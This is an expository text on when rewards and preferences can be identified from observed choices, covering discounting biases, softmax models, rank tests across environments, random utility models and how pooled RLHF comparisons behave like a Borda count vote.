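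In their example, a man can go home or buy a gym membership, which has a reward of −1. If he buys it, he can then exercise, with a reward of −16, and enjoy the benefits one step later, with a reward of 30. Going home is always worth 0. With k = 1, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it looks better than going home. Once he has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so he would rather go home.

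What he does depends on how he deals with this reversal. A *resolute* man sticks to his original plan, buys the membership and exercises. A *naïve* man buys it expecting to exercise, but then goes home instead. A *sophisticated* man foresees that he wouldn't exercise and doesn't buy it. An analyst who watched the naïve man and assumed he was an exact optimiser with an ordinary discount factor would have to conclude that he doesn't mind paying for a membership he never uses.

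Skalse and Abate prove that even if the analyst knows the man is naïve and knows his discounting exactly, his choices with softmax noise leave one number per state undetermined in his reward function, as they do under ordinary discounting. They prove the same for sophisticated people, but leave the exact answer open for resolute people, whose choices can depend on the date as well as the state.

The free numbers matter if the analyst wants to know what the man would do if he discounted consistently. These two reward functions produce the same naïve behaviour:

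| Action | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go home at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the membership | −1 | 14 |
| Exercise | −16 | −46 |
| Go home after buying | 0 | −30 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |

Under either set of rewards, buying looks 1 better than going home at the start, and exercising looks 1 worse than going home later. But with an ordinary discount factor of 0.9, buying and exercising is worth 8.9 under the true rewards and −3.1 under the alternative ones, so the alternative rewards wrongly imply that he should go straight home. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps, whenever the two ways of discounting give different weights to the next step.

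### Beliefs and wants

A person's choices also depend on what she expects to happen. Suppose a woman can decline a gamble, an option worth 0 to her, or pay a stake of 4 to take it. She accepts with probability 0.27. With σ = 1, the gamble is worth log(0.27/0.73) to her, or about −1. This equals the value of the prize times her believed chance of winning, minus 4, so the product is about 3. The prize could be worth 10 to her with a believed chance of 0.3, or 6 with a believed chance of 0.5.

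The observer can distinguish these explanations by changing the gamble, but not by repeating it. If the prize rises by 2, she will accept 40% of the time if she believes her chance of winning is 0.3, and 50% of the time if she believes it is 0.5. An observer who isn't sure of her temperature can find it by reducing the stake by 1, which raises the value of the gamble by 1 whatever she believes. These tests assume she judges gambles by their average outcome. If she dislikes risk, she may look like someone who doubts her chances.

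An observer who is wrong about a person's beliefs can even infer the opposite reward. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so the better hand wins. She may want the money and expect to win because Bob is unlikely to hold those cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems so confident. Seeing how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, or knowing how she reached her decision, would help show which explanation is right.

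The assumption that people have rational expectations would settle the question without further data, but it is least plausible just after circumstances have changed, when people may not yet know the new probabilities.

### Which mistakes leave the reward usable

Any model of how people decide will be somewhat wrong, so the analyst needs to know which mistakes matter. Skalse and Abate (2024) define this precisely. Suppose a person with reward function R follows the rule g, which produces the policy g(R). The analyst assumes the rule f and finds a reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The rule f is *robust* to g if, for every R, every such R′ is equivalent to R. The definition also requires that f and g differ, that f would lead to an equivalent reward function if it were correct, and that every policy g produces is possible under f.

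Two reward functions are weakly equivalent if they have the same best policies, and strongly equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Strong equivalence matters when a planner can't find the best policy and has to compare imperfect ones. Both kinds of equivalence are defined for a particular set of transition probabilities and discount factor.

The results also depend on which version of softmax choice the analyst assumes. In the commuter's version, which Skalse and Abate call maximal causal entropy, she values each action expecting her later choices to be noisy too. In the version they call Boltzmann-rational, a person values each action as if all her later choices would be perfect.

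Suppose a woman chooses between a street with one restaurant, worth 1 to her, and a street with ten restaurants worth 0.5 each. With σ = 1 and no discounting within the evening, she picks the second street 38% of the time if she is Boltzmann-rational. Under the commuter's rule she picks it 86% of the time, because ten restaurants give her ten chances to find one that suits her mood.

| Rule the analyst assumes | What the analyst gets wrong | What is sure to be right |
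|---|---|---|
| Either version of softmax | Temperature | The ranking of all policies |
| Boltzmann-rational | The pattern of her mistakes, if she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | The best policies |
| Exact optimality | Anything | Nothing |
| Any of these | Discount factor | Nothing |
| Any of these | Transition probabilities | Nothing |

An analyst who assumes the wrong pattern of mistakes can infer the wrong rewards. Suppose a man has three options worth 3, 2 and 0 to him, and he picks the best one 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An analyst who assumes softmax choice correctly infers which option is best, but wrongly concludes that the other two are equally good. An analyst who assumes exact optimality has to conclude that all three are equally good, because every option the man ever picks must count as one of the best.

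Even a small error in the discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In the two-state example, the leftover reward was the error in the discount factor times v, and v can be arbitrarily large. Errors in the transition probabilities have a similar effect. Skalse and Abate also measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where a small distance means that little is lost by planning with the wrong one. If the discount factor or the transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

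These results describe the worst case over all possible reward functions. If an analyst has good reason to think that no state is better than another by more than 20, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor would distort the comparison between two next states by at most 0.2. That may well be tolerable, but the limit of 20 has to come from outside evidence.

Skalse and Abate also prove that for any rule under which behaviour varies smoothly with rewards, including both versions of softmax, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the proof relies on people who are almost indifferent. If someone would pick one of two options 50.25% of the time and the observer records 49.9%, the observer infers the opposite preference. Observers can often avoid this error by ignoring preferences that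 are close to zero.

According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues found experimentally that wrong behavioural models can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards, and that the errors shrink as the models improve.

### Optimality, softmax or a bias model

Softmax choice is a sensible default because it is robust to a wrong temperature and, in its Boltzmann-rational version, to many patterns of mistakes. For an analyst who uses it, measuring the discount factor and transition probabilities is a better use of effort than refining the noise model.

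Exact optimality is plausible for an expert doing a familiar, high-stakes task, and it requires no assumption about the pattern of mistakes. It is also easy to test. Rawat and Rust point out that an exact optimiser normally has only one best action in each state, so if someone takes different actions in the same state, that is evidence against the model. An analyst can defend the model by arguing that the person had private reasons that the record leaves out. But if the person's choices still vary once the record includes everything they could plausibly be reacting to, and they aren't indifferent between the actions, exact optimality is wrong.

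Softmax is harder to reject. If the rewards can take any values, it fits every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability, so rejecting it requires data from more than one setting, such as from before and after the available options change. Suppose a commuter drives on half of mornings and takes a blue bus on the other half, and the bus company then paints half of its buses red. If the model treats red and blue buses as separate options, each worth as much to her as the blue bus was before, it predicts that she will now drive on only a third of mornings. If she still drives on half, that model is wrong.

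Payments provide another test. In a one-off choice where the reward rises in proportion to money, each euro added to an option should change the log odds of choosing it by the same amount. If losing €1 affects someone twice as much as gaining €1, the analyst needs a model in which losses weigh more than gains.

A fitted bias model is worth its extra parameters when there is separate evidence for the bias. An analyst can test for hyperbolic discounting by offering someone a choice between €10 today and €11 tomorrow, and then between €10 in 30 days and €11 in 31 days. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per day takes the €10 today, because he values €11 tomorrow at only €5.50, but prefers to wait the extra day when both payments are a month away. Someone with a constant discount factor makes the same choice both times, apart from noise.

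The analyst can distinguish naïve from sophisticated people by offering the man at the gym a contract that fines him heavily if he buys a membership and then doesn't exercise. If he is sophisticated, he would pay up to 1 for this contract, because it would make him exercise, as he now wants to. If he is naïve, he would pay nothing, because he expects to exercise anyway.

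## Using several environments to narrow the reward

The commuter's true rewards and the logarithmic ones both fit her past behaviour, but they predict different responses to the overnight fuel service. If her employer starts the service, her response will show which prediction was right. It will also show how much she values a full tank, which we could not infer from her earlier behaviour.

With the service, only today's rewards affect her choice. She drives on 73% of mornings, so driving on a full tank must be worth 1.00 more to her today than taking the train. Before the service, she drove on 60% of full-tank mornings, so driving had an advantage of only 0.41. The risk of a low tank the next day therefore reduced the advantage of driving by 0.59. That risk was one half and her discount factor is 0.9, so a full tank must have been worth 0.59/(0.5 × 0.9) = 1.31 more to her than a low one.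 Together with her old choices, this number determines all four rewards up to a constant, including the two for a low tank, which she never has under the service.

### Two settings and one reward function

For one softmax chooser in one setting, the value v(s) of each state is free. A second setting, with other transition probabilities or another discount factor, brings free values of its own, but they have to lead to the same rewards. Write π, p, β and v for the policy, transition probabilities, discount factor and state values in one setting, and ρ, q, δ and u for the same things in the other. If the reward function is the same in both, then for every state and action

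σ log π(a | s) + v(s) − β Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) = σ log ρ(a | s) + u(s) − δ Σ q(s′ | s, a) u(s′).

The observer knows everything in these equations except v and u.

Cao and colleagues call the two settings *value-distinguishing* if the equations

w(s) − β Σ p(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = z(s) − δ Σ q(s′ | s, a) z(s′)

can hold for every state and action only when at least one of the functions w and z is constant. The left side is a change in the rewards that has no effect on behaviour in one setting, and the right side is a change that has no effect in the other. So the condition says that no change in the rewards can go unnoticed in both settings, apart from adding the same number to all of them.

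They prove that if the settings are value-distinguishing, either exactly one reward function, up to a constant, fits both policies, or none does. The proof is short. If two pairs of state values both solve the equations that contain the policies, the differences between them solve the equations for w and z, so one of the differences is constant. The observer therefore knows the state values in that setting up to a constant, and the theorem for a single setting gives the rewards.

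Cao and colleagues also tested this by simulating a person with ten states and five actions. Using her exact policy at a discount factor of 0.95 and starting from six random guesses, their program found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added her policy at a discount factor of 0.25, the program recovered the true rewards up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large. Because they supplied the exact policies, this confirms the theorem but gives little evidence of how well the method works with a limited number of observed choices.

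### The person with two states, seen twice

The person with two states switches out of state 0 with probability 0.8 and stays in state 1 with probability 0.7 when her discount factor is 0.9. Suppose the observer also sees her choose with a discount factor of 0. She would choose this way on the last day before she moves away, because her choices then have no later consequences.

With a discount factor of 0, the log odds of her choices are simply the differences between today's rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, they also include 0.9[v(1) − v(0)], because both of her usual choices take her to state 1. Each state therefore gives its own equation for v(1) − v(0):

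- state 0: 0.9[v(1) − v(0)] = log(0.8/0.2) − her log odds of switching at a discount factor of 0
- state 1: 0.9[v(1) − v(0)] = log(0.7/0.3) − her log odds of staying at a discount factor of 0

If she still switches with probability 0.8 and stays with probability 0.7, both equations give v(1) − v(0) = 0. The observer then knows that her rewards are the level ones, up to a constant. Under the tilted rewards, she would almost never leave state 0 if she ignored the future.

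Now suppose she switches out of state 0 with probability 0.6 instead, but still stays in state 1 with probability 0.7. The equation for state 0 gives v(1) − v(0) = 1.09, and the equation for state 1 still gives 0, so no reward function fits both observations. Either her rewards differed between the two occasions or the behavioural model is wrong (her temperature may have changed, for example, or she may still have given the future some weight), but the contradiction doesn't show which.

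### A test that a computer can run

The value-distinguishing condition refers to all possible functions w and z, so it is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. They write down the coefficients of v and u in each equation and count how many of the equations are independent of each other, a number known as the *rank*. For the person with two states, the coefficients are:

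| State | Action | v(0) | v(1) | u(0) | u(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stay | 0.1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | switch | 1 | −0.9 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | stay | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | switch | −0.9 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Subtracting "stay" from "switch" gives 0.9[v(0) − v(1)] in state 0 and −0.9[v(0) − v(1)] in state 1. These are the same apart from the sign, so only three of the four rows are independent.

Rolland and colleagues prove that two settings determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is twice the number of states minus one, so a rank of 3 is enough here. One is subtracted because the constant cannot be identified from behaviour. They also prove that their test is equivalent to the value-distinguishing condition, and they extend the test to any number of settings.

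The leftover equation exposed the contradiction when she switched with probability 0.6. Larger problems with more than two actions have more of these checks. With 100 states and five actions, 199 of the 500 equations determine the state values, leaving 301 to test whether one reward function fits both records.

If only the discount factor differs between environments, the test is simpler. Two discount factors are enough if every non-constant function of the state has an expected value tomorrow that depends, in at least one state, on what the person does today. They are enough for the commuter, because driving and taking the train give her different chances of a full tank. They are not enough for someone whose actions have no effect on tomorrow, because she makes the same choices whatever weight she gives to the future.

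In simulations, most differences between settings were enough to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions, and the reward was identifiable from every pair. It was also identifiable on a grid of 100 squares where moves went astray 40% of the time in one setting and 20% in the other, with the same discount factor in both. But real environments have more structure than random ones, and some kinds of structure make the reward unidentifiable however many settings the observer sees.

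### What nobody controls

Suppose that the commuter's state also includes the weather and that rain tomorrow depends only on rain today. If rain made driving and taking the train worse by the same amount, whether 1 or 1,000, she would behave exactly as before, because she can't avoid the rain by choosing differently.

Rolland and colleagues call a variable *exogenous* if its next value depends only on its current value, not on the person's actions or the rest of the state. They prove that when the state includes such a variable, observing the person in more settings never determines the reward up to a constant, even if the variable behaves differently in each setting. For example, watching the commuter in both a wet city and a dry one isn't enough, because the observer can add one number to all rewards on rainy days and another to all rewards on dry days without changing the choices those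 rewards predict.

This seriously limits welfare comparisons, since demand, prices and the state of the economy are often outside a person's control. It matters less for predictions. As long as she can't control the weather she works in, the added numbers don't affect what she does, so the observer can predict her behaviour without knowing them. If she could pay to work somewhere dry, the numbers could affect her choice, and the observer would need to know them.

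Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test for such cases, which shows whether the settings already observed determine behaviour in a new one. The idea is that if the observer would learn nothing more about the person's rewards by watching her in the new setting, then every reward function that fits the old data predicts the same behaviour there. In one experiment, wind pushed an agent around a grid with 400 states. Records from four settings with different winds did not determine the reward, but they determined behaviour under new wind patterns, and further settings added no information.

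They also tested a standard model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons outside its control. With 20 levels of capital and 20 of productivity, identifying the reward requires a rank of 799. Two settings with different volatility gave a rank of only 552, but that was enough to predict the firm's behaviour at a much higher volatility.

The reward became identifiable under the assumption that it is a weighted sum of three known quantities: output, remaining capital and investment. This leaves three weights to find instead of thousands of separate rewards. It also means that productivity affects the firm's reward only through output, which rules out the arbitrary numbers that the observer could otherwise add. The assumption is reasonable for a firm that maximises profit, but harder to justify for a commuter in the rain.

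### When the settings are nearly the same

Passing the rank test means that unlimited data would determine the reward, but a few thousand observations may still give a poor estimate. They will if the two settings are almost identical.

Suppose the person with two states really has the level rewards, so her policy is the same at any discount factor. The observer knows it exactly at 0.9, but has only a sample of her choices at a second discount factor, and records 79% and 68.7%, each about one percentage point too low. The true value of v(1) − v(0) is 0. The estimate depends heavily on the second discount factor:

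| Second discount factor | Estimate of v(1) − v(0) | Predicted switching out of state 0 if she ignores the future |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 79% |
| 0.89 | 6.7 | 1% |

The same error throws the estimate off about 100 times as much in the second row, because solving the equations requires dividing by the difference between the discount factors, which is 0.9 in the first row and 0.01 in the second. An error of one point is typical after about 1,600 choices in state 0. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations, so the observer would need about 10,000 times as many to make the estimate at 0.89 as accurate as the one at 0.

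Mathematicians call equations like these *badly conditioned*. Cao and colleagues recommend checking for this with the singular values of the table of coefficients, which measure how strongly the equations respond to different combinations of the unknowns. The smallest is always zero because of the constant. The second smallest shows how well the data determine the remaining combination that is hardest to identify. For the person with two states, this value is 0.81 when the second discount factor is 0, and 0.0075 when the factor is 0.89.

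The same number protects against errors in the transition probabilities. Rank is fragile, because a tiny error in the estimated probabilities can make two settings look different enough when they aren't. Rolland and colleagues prove that the conclusion is safe if the second smallest singular value, computed from the estimates, is larger than

ε × √(2 × number of actions) × the larger discount factor,

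where ε limits the error in the estimated transition matrix for each action. In the two-state example, suppose the only uncertainty is how often the switch works. If the second discount factor is 0, the observer can misjudge this by up to 22 percentage points. If it is 0.89, the margin is only 0.2 points. Being inside the margin guarantees that the reward is identifiable, but not that the estimate is accurate.

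An observer should therefore prefer a second setting very different from the original, such as a last day or a free refill every night. But a large change in someone's circumstances may also change what she wants.

### Letting the experimenter choose

An experimenter may be able to design useful environments instead of waiting for them to arise. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) ask how much such an experimenter could learn about a person who always takes the best action and whose reward depends only on her current state. They first consider an experimenter who can set the transition probabilities at will.

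Their method has two stages. To find the best state, the experimenter pairs the states and lets the person either stay where she is or move to the other state in the pair. Her choice shows which of the two she prefers. One experiment covers all the pairs, so it halves the number of candidates. Seven experiments find the best of 100 states. The same procedure finds the worst.

In each of the other states, the experimenter then offers the person a choice between staying there for good and taking a gamble that sends her permanently to the best state with some probability and otherwise to the worst. If she takes the gamble when the chance of the best state is 70% but refuses it at 60%, her current state lies between 60% and 70% of the way from worst to best. Each further experiment can halve the range for all the states at once. Seven more experiments narrow every range to less than 1%, so about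 20 are enough for 100 states. In general, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error.

This determines every reward relative to the best and the worst, but no choice of environments can determine the scale. Amin and Singh treat the scale as a choice of units, like dollars or cents, and it doesn't affect predictions of what an exact optimiser will do in the same states. But it is needed to tell whether a payment of €5 would change a person's mind, or whether she cares more than her neighbour.

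Amin and Singh accept that such a powerful experimenter is unrealistic, and also study one who can only pick from a fixed list of settings. They suggest choosing, at each step, the setting that is guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions, and prove that this rule needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible plan. Their example uses mazes on a grid of 100 squares, where one square is worth 10, five are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. Even the best method they tried with a single maze had an average error of more than 5 on the square it misjudged most. An experimenter can move the walls to lengthen the path to the more valuable square and see how many extra steps the agent will take to reach it.

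### When the end is known

A single environment can substitute for several if the person knows when her decisions will end. With many days left, she takes future rewards into account, and on the last day she considers only the immediate reward, so the record contains both kinds of choice. This helps only if her reward function is the same every day.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies softmax choosers who take a fixed number of steps, using actions whose results are certain. An observer can work out the difference in total reward between two complete paths from the same starting point by comparing how often each is taken. The observer then has to divide these totals among the individual steps, which is possible if the paths are varied enough.

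An example from Cao and colleagues shows how this works. A person starts in state A, from which she can go to B or C. From B she has to go to A, and from C to B. Consider these paths through seven states, and suppose for simplicity that rewards depend only on the state and that she doesn't discount:

| Path | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C B A C B A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
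| A B A C B A B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A B A B A B A | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The top two paths differ only in that one visit to C becomes a visit to B, so their frequencies show how much more B is worth than C. The bottom two differ only in that one visit to C becomes a visit to A. Together, these comparisons give all the rewards up to a constant.

This fails if the environment has a fixed rhythm. Suppose a shift worker alternates between morning states and evening states, and her discount factor is 0.9. Adding 0.9 to every morning reward and subtracting 1 from every evening reward doesn't change what she does, because she can't have more mornings or fewer evenings. Kim and colleagues prove that, when every state and action can eventually lead to every other, a long enough record determines the reward if and only if there is no such rhythm, meaning that no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of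 every loop. One repeatable action that leaves the person in the same state guarantees this, so they advise neuroscientists who build mazes for mice to let the mice stay still.

Cao and colleagues extend the result to settings where actions have uncertain outcomes and the reward at the end is known. They use two conditions. *Full access* means that, after some fixed number of steps from the starting state, the person could be in any state. Each sequence of actions also gives a pattern of expected time in each state, with later time discounted, and *full action-rank* means that the number of linearly independent patterns equals the number of states. When full access holds, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if full action-rank also holds, and is not identifiable otherwise. Kim and colleagues give an extreme example of a person whose next state is completely random whatever she does.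 Her choices would not show whether one state was worth 10 more than the others.

The method needs many records that run from start to finish, because the policy changes as the end approaches. It also assumes that the person or animal knows when the end will come and plans for it. That is plausible for a worker with a fixed retirement date, but a mouse in an experiment probably doesn't know when the session will end.

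### Restrictions on the reward

If rewards depend only on the state and not on the action, one setting can be enough. If a person then takes one action more often than another, the difference must come from the states the actions lead to. For the person with two states, the choices in state 0 require 0.9[v(1) − v(0)] = log(0.8/0.2), so v(1) − v(0) = 1.54. The choices in state 1 require 0.9[v(1) − v(0)] = log(0.7/0.3), so v(1) − v(0) = 0.94. The two values contradict each other, so her rewards must depend on her action as well as her state.

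If she stayed in state 1 with probability 0.8, both equations would give 1.54, so being in state 1 would be worth that much more to her than being in state 0. Cao and colleagues prove that when the results of actions are certain and some state-only reward fits, that reward is unique up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked. Two states are linked if the person can reach either of them in one step from the same state, so that her choice there compares them, or if a chain of such pairs connects them.

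Economists often use a weaker assumption, called an *exclusion restriction*, that some variable affects the future but not today's reward. Suppose a garage occasionally offers a free overnight refill to anyone who drives that day, rarely enough that the commuter doesn't plan around it. On a full-tank morning with an offer, her tank will be full tomorrow whether she drives or not, so she drives 73% of the time, compared with 60% on other full-tank mornings. If the offer doesn't affect how much she enjoys driving that day, this comparison gives the same information as the employer's permanent service, without waiting for the environment to change. But if the garage makes its offers on sunny days, when driving is more pleasant, the comparison is misleading.

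A further restriction can also reveal her discount factor, β. If the observer doesn't know β, they can learn only from the garage's offers that β times the difference in value between a full and a low tank is 1.18. Suppose the train is equally pleasant whatever is in the tank. She takes it on 39.9% of full-tank mornings and 45.5% of low-tank mornings, and it leaves the tank as it was, so log(45.5/39.9) = 0.13 must equal (1 − β) times the same difference in value. The two numbers add up to the difference in value, which is therefore 1.31, and β is 1.18/1.31 = 0.9.

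### The reward has to stay the same

All of these methods assume that the reward function stayed the same between the observations they compare. Rolland and colleagues suggest applying their results to one person in an environment that changes over time, as in economics and finance, provided that the person's reward stays fixed. A change in the reward can cause a mismatch between the equations, as happened when the probability of switching fell to 0.6, but some changes cause no mismatch.

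Suppose the person with two states has the level rewards while her discount factor is 0.9, but by the time the observer sees her with a discount factor of 0, ending the day in state 1 is worth 0.45 less to her. This lowers the advantage of switching in state 0 from 1.39 to 0.94, and the advantage of staying in state 1 from 0.85 to 0.40. She now switches from state 0 with probability 0.718 and stays in state 1 with probability 0.598. Both equations give v(1) − v(0) = 0.5, so the observer concludes that one reward function explains all her choices, even though her rewards have changed.

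More states and actions would not help. If the transitions are the same on both occasions and only the discount factor differs, any change in how much she values arriving in particular states can go undetected, because some unchanging reward function fits both records. In a problem with 100 states and five actions, the records would pass all 301 checks. Such changes in taste are common, since people often grow tired of a place or become fond of one.

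The mistake shows up if she returns to the original setting. When her discount factor is 0.9 again, the observer expects her to switch out of state 0 with probability 0.8 and stay in state 1 with probability 0.7, as before, but she does so with probabilities 0.73 and 0.61. Going back isn't always possible, though, and sometimes the two records come from different people. If the second record came from someone who had always liked state 1 that much less, the equations would agree just as well, even though nobody's tastes had changed.

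## People with different rewards in one population

When people have different rewards, the observer wants to know which rewards exist in the population and how common each one is. Many records don't show who made each choice, so the observer knows only what share of people chose each option.

The standard way to describe such data is the *random utility model*, which H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak introduced around 1960. Each person ranks the options and always takes the highest-ranked one on offer. The share of people who choose x from a menu is therefore the share who rank x above everything else on it. The choices are one-off, so potential shaping plays no part. The question is whether an observer who knows these shares for every possible menu can work out what share of people hold each ranking.

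### Two villages with the same choices

They do if there are at most three options, but generally not if there are more, as Turansick (2021) explains in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*. The standard counterexample comes from Peter Fishburn. Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, present it with an apple (a), a banana (b), some cherries (c) and a dragonfruit (d). Imagine two villages with these rankings, best first:

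| Village | Half the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry village | a b c d | b a d c |
| Dragonfruit village | a b d c | b a c d |

The two villages have the same choice shares on every menu. If a menu has both an apple and a banana, half the people in each village take the apple and half take the banana. If it has only one of the two, everyone takes that one. If it has only cherries and a dragonfruit, half take the cherries and half take the dragonfruit.

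Yet the villages have no ranking in common. In the cherry village, everyone who prefers apples to bananas also prefers cherries to dragonfruit, while in the dragonfruit village everyone who prefers apples to bananas prefers dragonfruit to cherries. Suppose a canteen sells bags that hold either an apple with cherries or a banana with a dragonfruit. Everyone in the cherry village can get their favourite from each pair in one bag, but nobody in the dragonfruit village can.

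The shares show how many people prefer apples to bananas and how many prefer cherries to dragonfruit, but not how many have both preferences. Caradonna and Turansick prove that all ambiguity in this model is of this kind. If two populations make the same choices, one can be turned into the other by repeatedly taking two groups whose rankings have the same set of options at the top and swapping how they rank the rest.

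### When the shares are enough

Turansick shows that the shares determine the population if and only if no two of its rankings have the same set of options at the top, order that set differently, and order the remaining options differently. The cherry village fails this condition because both of its rankings put apples and bananas on top. A village split between a b c d and its reverse, d c b a, meets it, so no other population would make the same choices.

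With four or more options, an analyst can never determine the distribution of people's rankings from softmax choice shares alone. In the economists' account, people's private reasons give every ranking some probability, so many distributions of rankings produce the same shares. The analyst can still recover softmax rewards from those shares, but only by assuming that the private reasons for liking one option are unrelated to those for liking another.

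Other restrictions also give a unique answer. One is the *single-crossing* condition, which Apesteguia and colleagues introduced in 2017. The analyst orders the options, such as from cheapest to most expensive, and assumes that people can be lined up so that the preference between any two options reverses at most once along the line, always in the same direction. If the order is a, b, c, d, only the cherry village fits, with thrifty people preferring both apples and cherries. If dragonfruit are cheaper than cherries, only the dragonfruit village fits. The choices are the same in either case, so the analyst's ordering determines which village fits.

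Chambers and Turansick (2025), in *The limits of identification in discrete choice*, show that a model that limits which rankings of n options people can have is identifiable only if it allows at most (n − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2 rankings. With five options, that is 50 of the 120 possible rankings. With nine, it is 1,794 of 362,880, so the analyst has to rule out more than 99.5% of them in advance.

Offering lotteries can reduce the need for such restrictions. Suppose people can choose one of four coin tosses, each between two fruits: apple or cherries, apple or dragonfruit, banana or cherries, banana or dragonfruit. If they judge lotteries by expected utility, meaning the average value of the outcomes, people in the cherry village choose only the first and last, and people in the dragonfruit village choose only the middle two. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that choices between lotteries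 determine the whole distribution of preferences if everyone maximises expected utility. But *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) shows that under slightly looser theories of how people judge risk, the same choices can fit more than one distribution. They can even fit both a population that maximises expected utility and one that doesn't, so they may not reveal that the expected-utility assumption is wrong.

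### One reward for everyone

Many analysts fit a single reward function to everyone's choices instead of trying to recover the distribution of rewards in the population. This can give the wrong answer even about the average reward.

Suppose 75% of people prefer x to y by 1, the other 25% prefer y to x by 10, and everyone chooses by softmax with a temperature of 1. The majority choose x 73.1% of the time and the minority almost never do, so x gets 54.8% of all choices. An analyst who fits one reward function concludes that x is better by log(54.8/45.2) = 0.19. But the average advantage of x is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 10 = −1.75, so on average people would be better off with y.

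The error arises because making a strong preference even stronger barely changes choices. If the minority preferred y by only 5, they would still choose it 99.3% of the time, and the overall share of x would be 55.0% instead of 54.8%.

The pooled reward also gives poor predictions. If the reward of y rises by 1 for everyone, the pooled reward implies that the share of x will fall to 31%. In fact the majority become indifferent and the minority continue to choose y, so the share falls only to 37.5%.

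### Why pooled comparisons behave like a vote

Pooling affects chatbots trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, fit a reward function to the comparisons and train the chatbot to produce answers with a high reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when the comparisons depend on *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data used to fit the reward, such as who made the choice.

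In their model, each person always picks the option she values more, so answers vary only with the hidden context. The analyst fits one reward function using the softmax formula, with every pair of options equally common in the data. They prove that the fitted reward ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins.

This is because the best-fitting rewards make each option's predicted average share of wins match its observed share, apart from a small correction that keeps the rewards finite. Under softmax, an option with a higher reward has a higher predicted share against every opponent, so the options with the most wins must get the highest rewards.

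Suppose 60% of people rank three options x y z, and 40% rank them y z x:

| Option | Wins against x | Wins against y | Wins against z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The fitted reward puts y above x, although most people prefer x. If the analyst had never asked about z, the fitted reward would have put x above y. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who know this can also manipulate the result. If the 60% who prefer x falsely claimed to prefer z to y, the average for y would fall to 40% and x would come first.

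In their example of the harm this can do, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts the few who need the money.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that uses only comparisons of this kind will fail to rank the options by average utility in some population. For example, if 75% of people prefer x by 1, then x wins 75% of comparisons whether the others prefer y by 1 or by 10, but x has the higher average utility in the first case and y in the second.

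Pooling choices ranks options by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across options and have the same well-behaved distribution for each option. These conditions imply that preferences between any two options are spread symmetrically around their average, which is not the case when a small minority has very strong preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect hidden context, called *distributional preference learning*, which fits a range of values to each option instead of one number. They tested it on a dataset in which people judged some pairs of chatbot answers by helpfulness and other pairs by harmlessness. One version of the method attributed 89% of the variation in value to the answers themselves when trained only on the helpfulness data, and 77% when trained only on the harmlessness data. When it was trained on both, the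 figure fell to 53%, which correctly indicated hidden context.

They then scored answers by the low end of the fitted range, to penalise answers that people disagreed about. With an ordinary reward function, a harmful answer scored higher than a safe one on 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The best version of the new method reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. This is good evidence that the method can detect disagreement, but not that the fitted ranges describe real people. The method treats the values of two options as independent draws, whereas the two villages differ only in how tastes for different fruits are correlated.

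### Knowing who chose what

The simplest remedy is to record which group each person belongs to and fit a separate reward function to each group. In the example with 75% and 25%, this reveals that one group prefers x by 1 and the other prefers y by a lot. The size of the second group's preference is harder to estimate, because someone who prefers y by 10 chooses x only about once in 22,000 times. If people within a group, such as an income bracket, still have different rewards, their pooled choices have the same bias as before.

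Recording each person's choices across several questions helps even if the observer doesn't know which group each person belongs to. In the fruit example, the observer can tell the two villages apart by asking each person to choose once between an apple and a banana and once between cherries and a dragonfruit. People who take the apple also take the cherries in one village and the dragonfruit in the other. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) also mentions richer choice data as a way to restore uniqueness.

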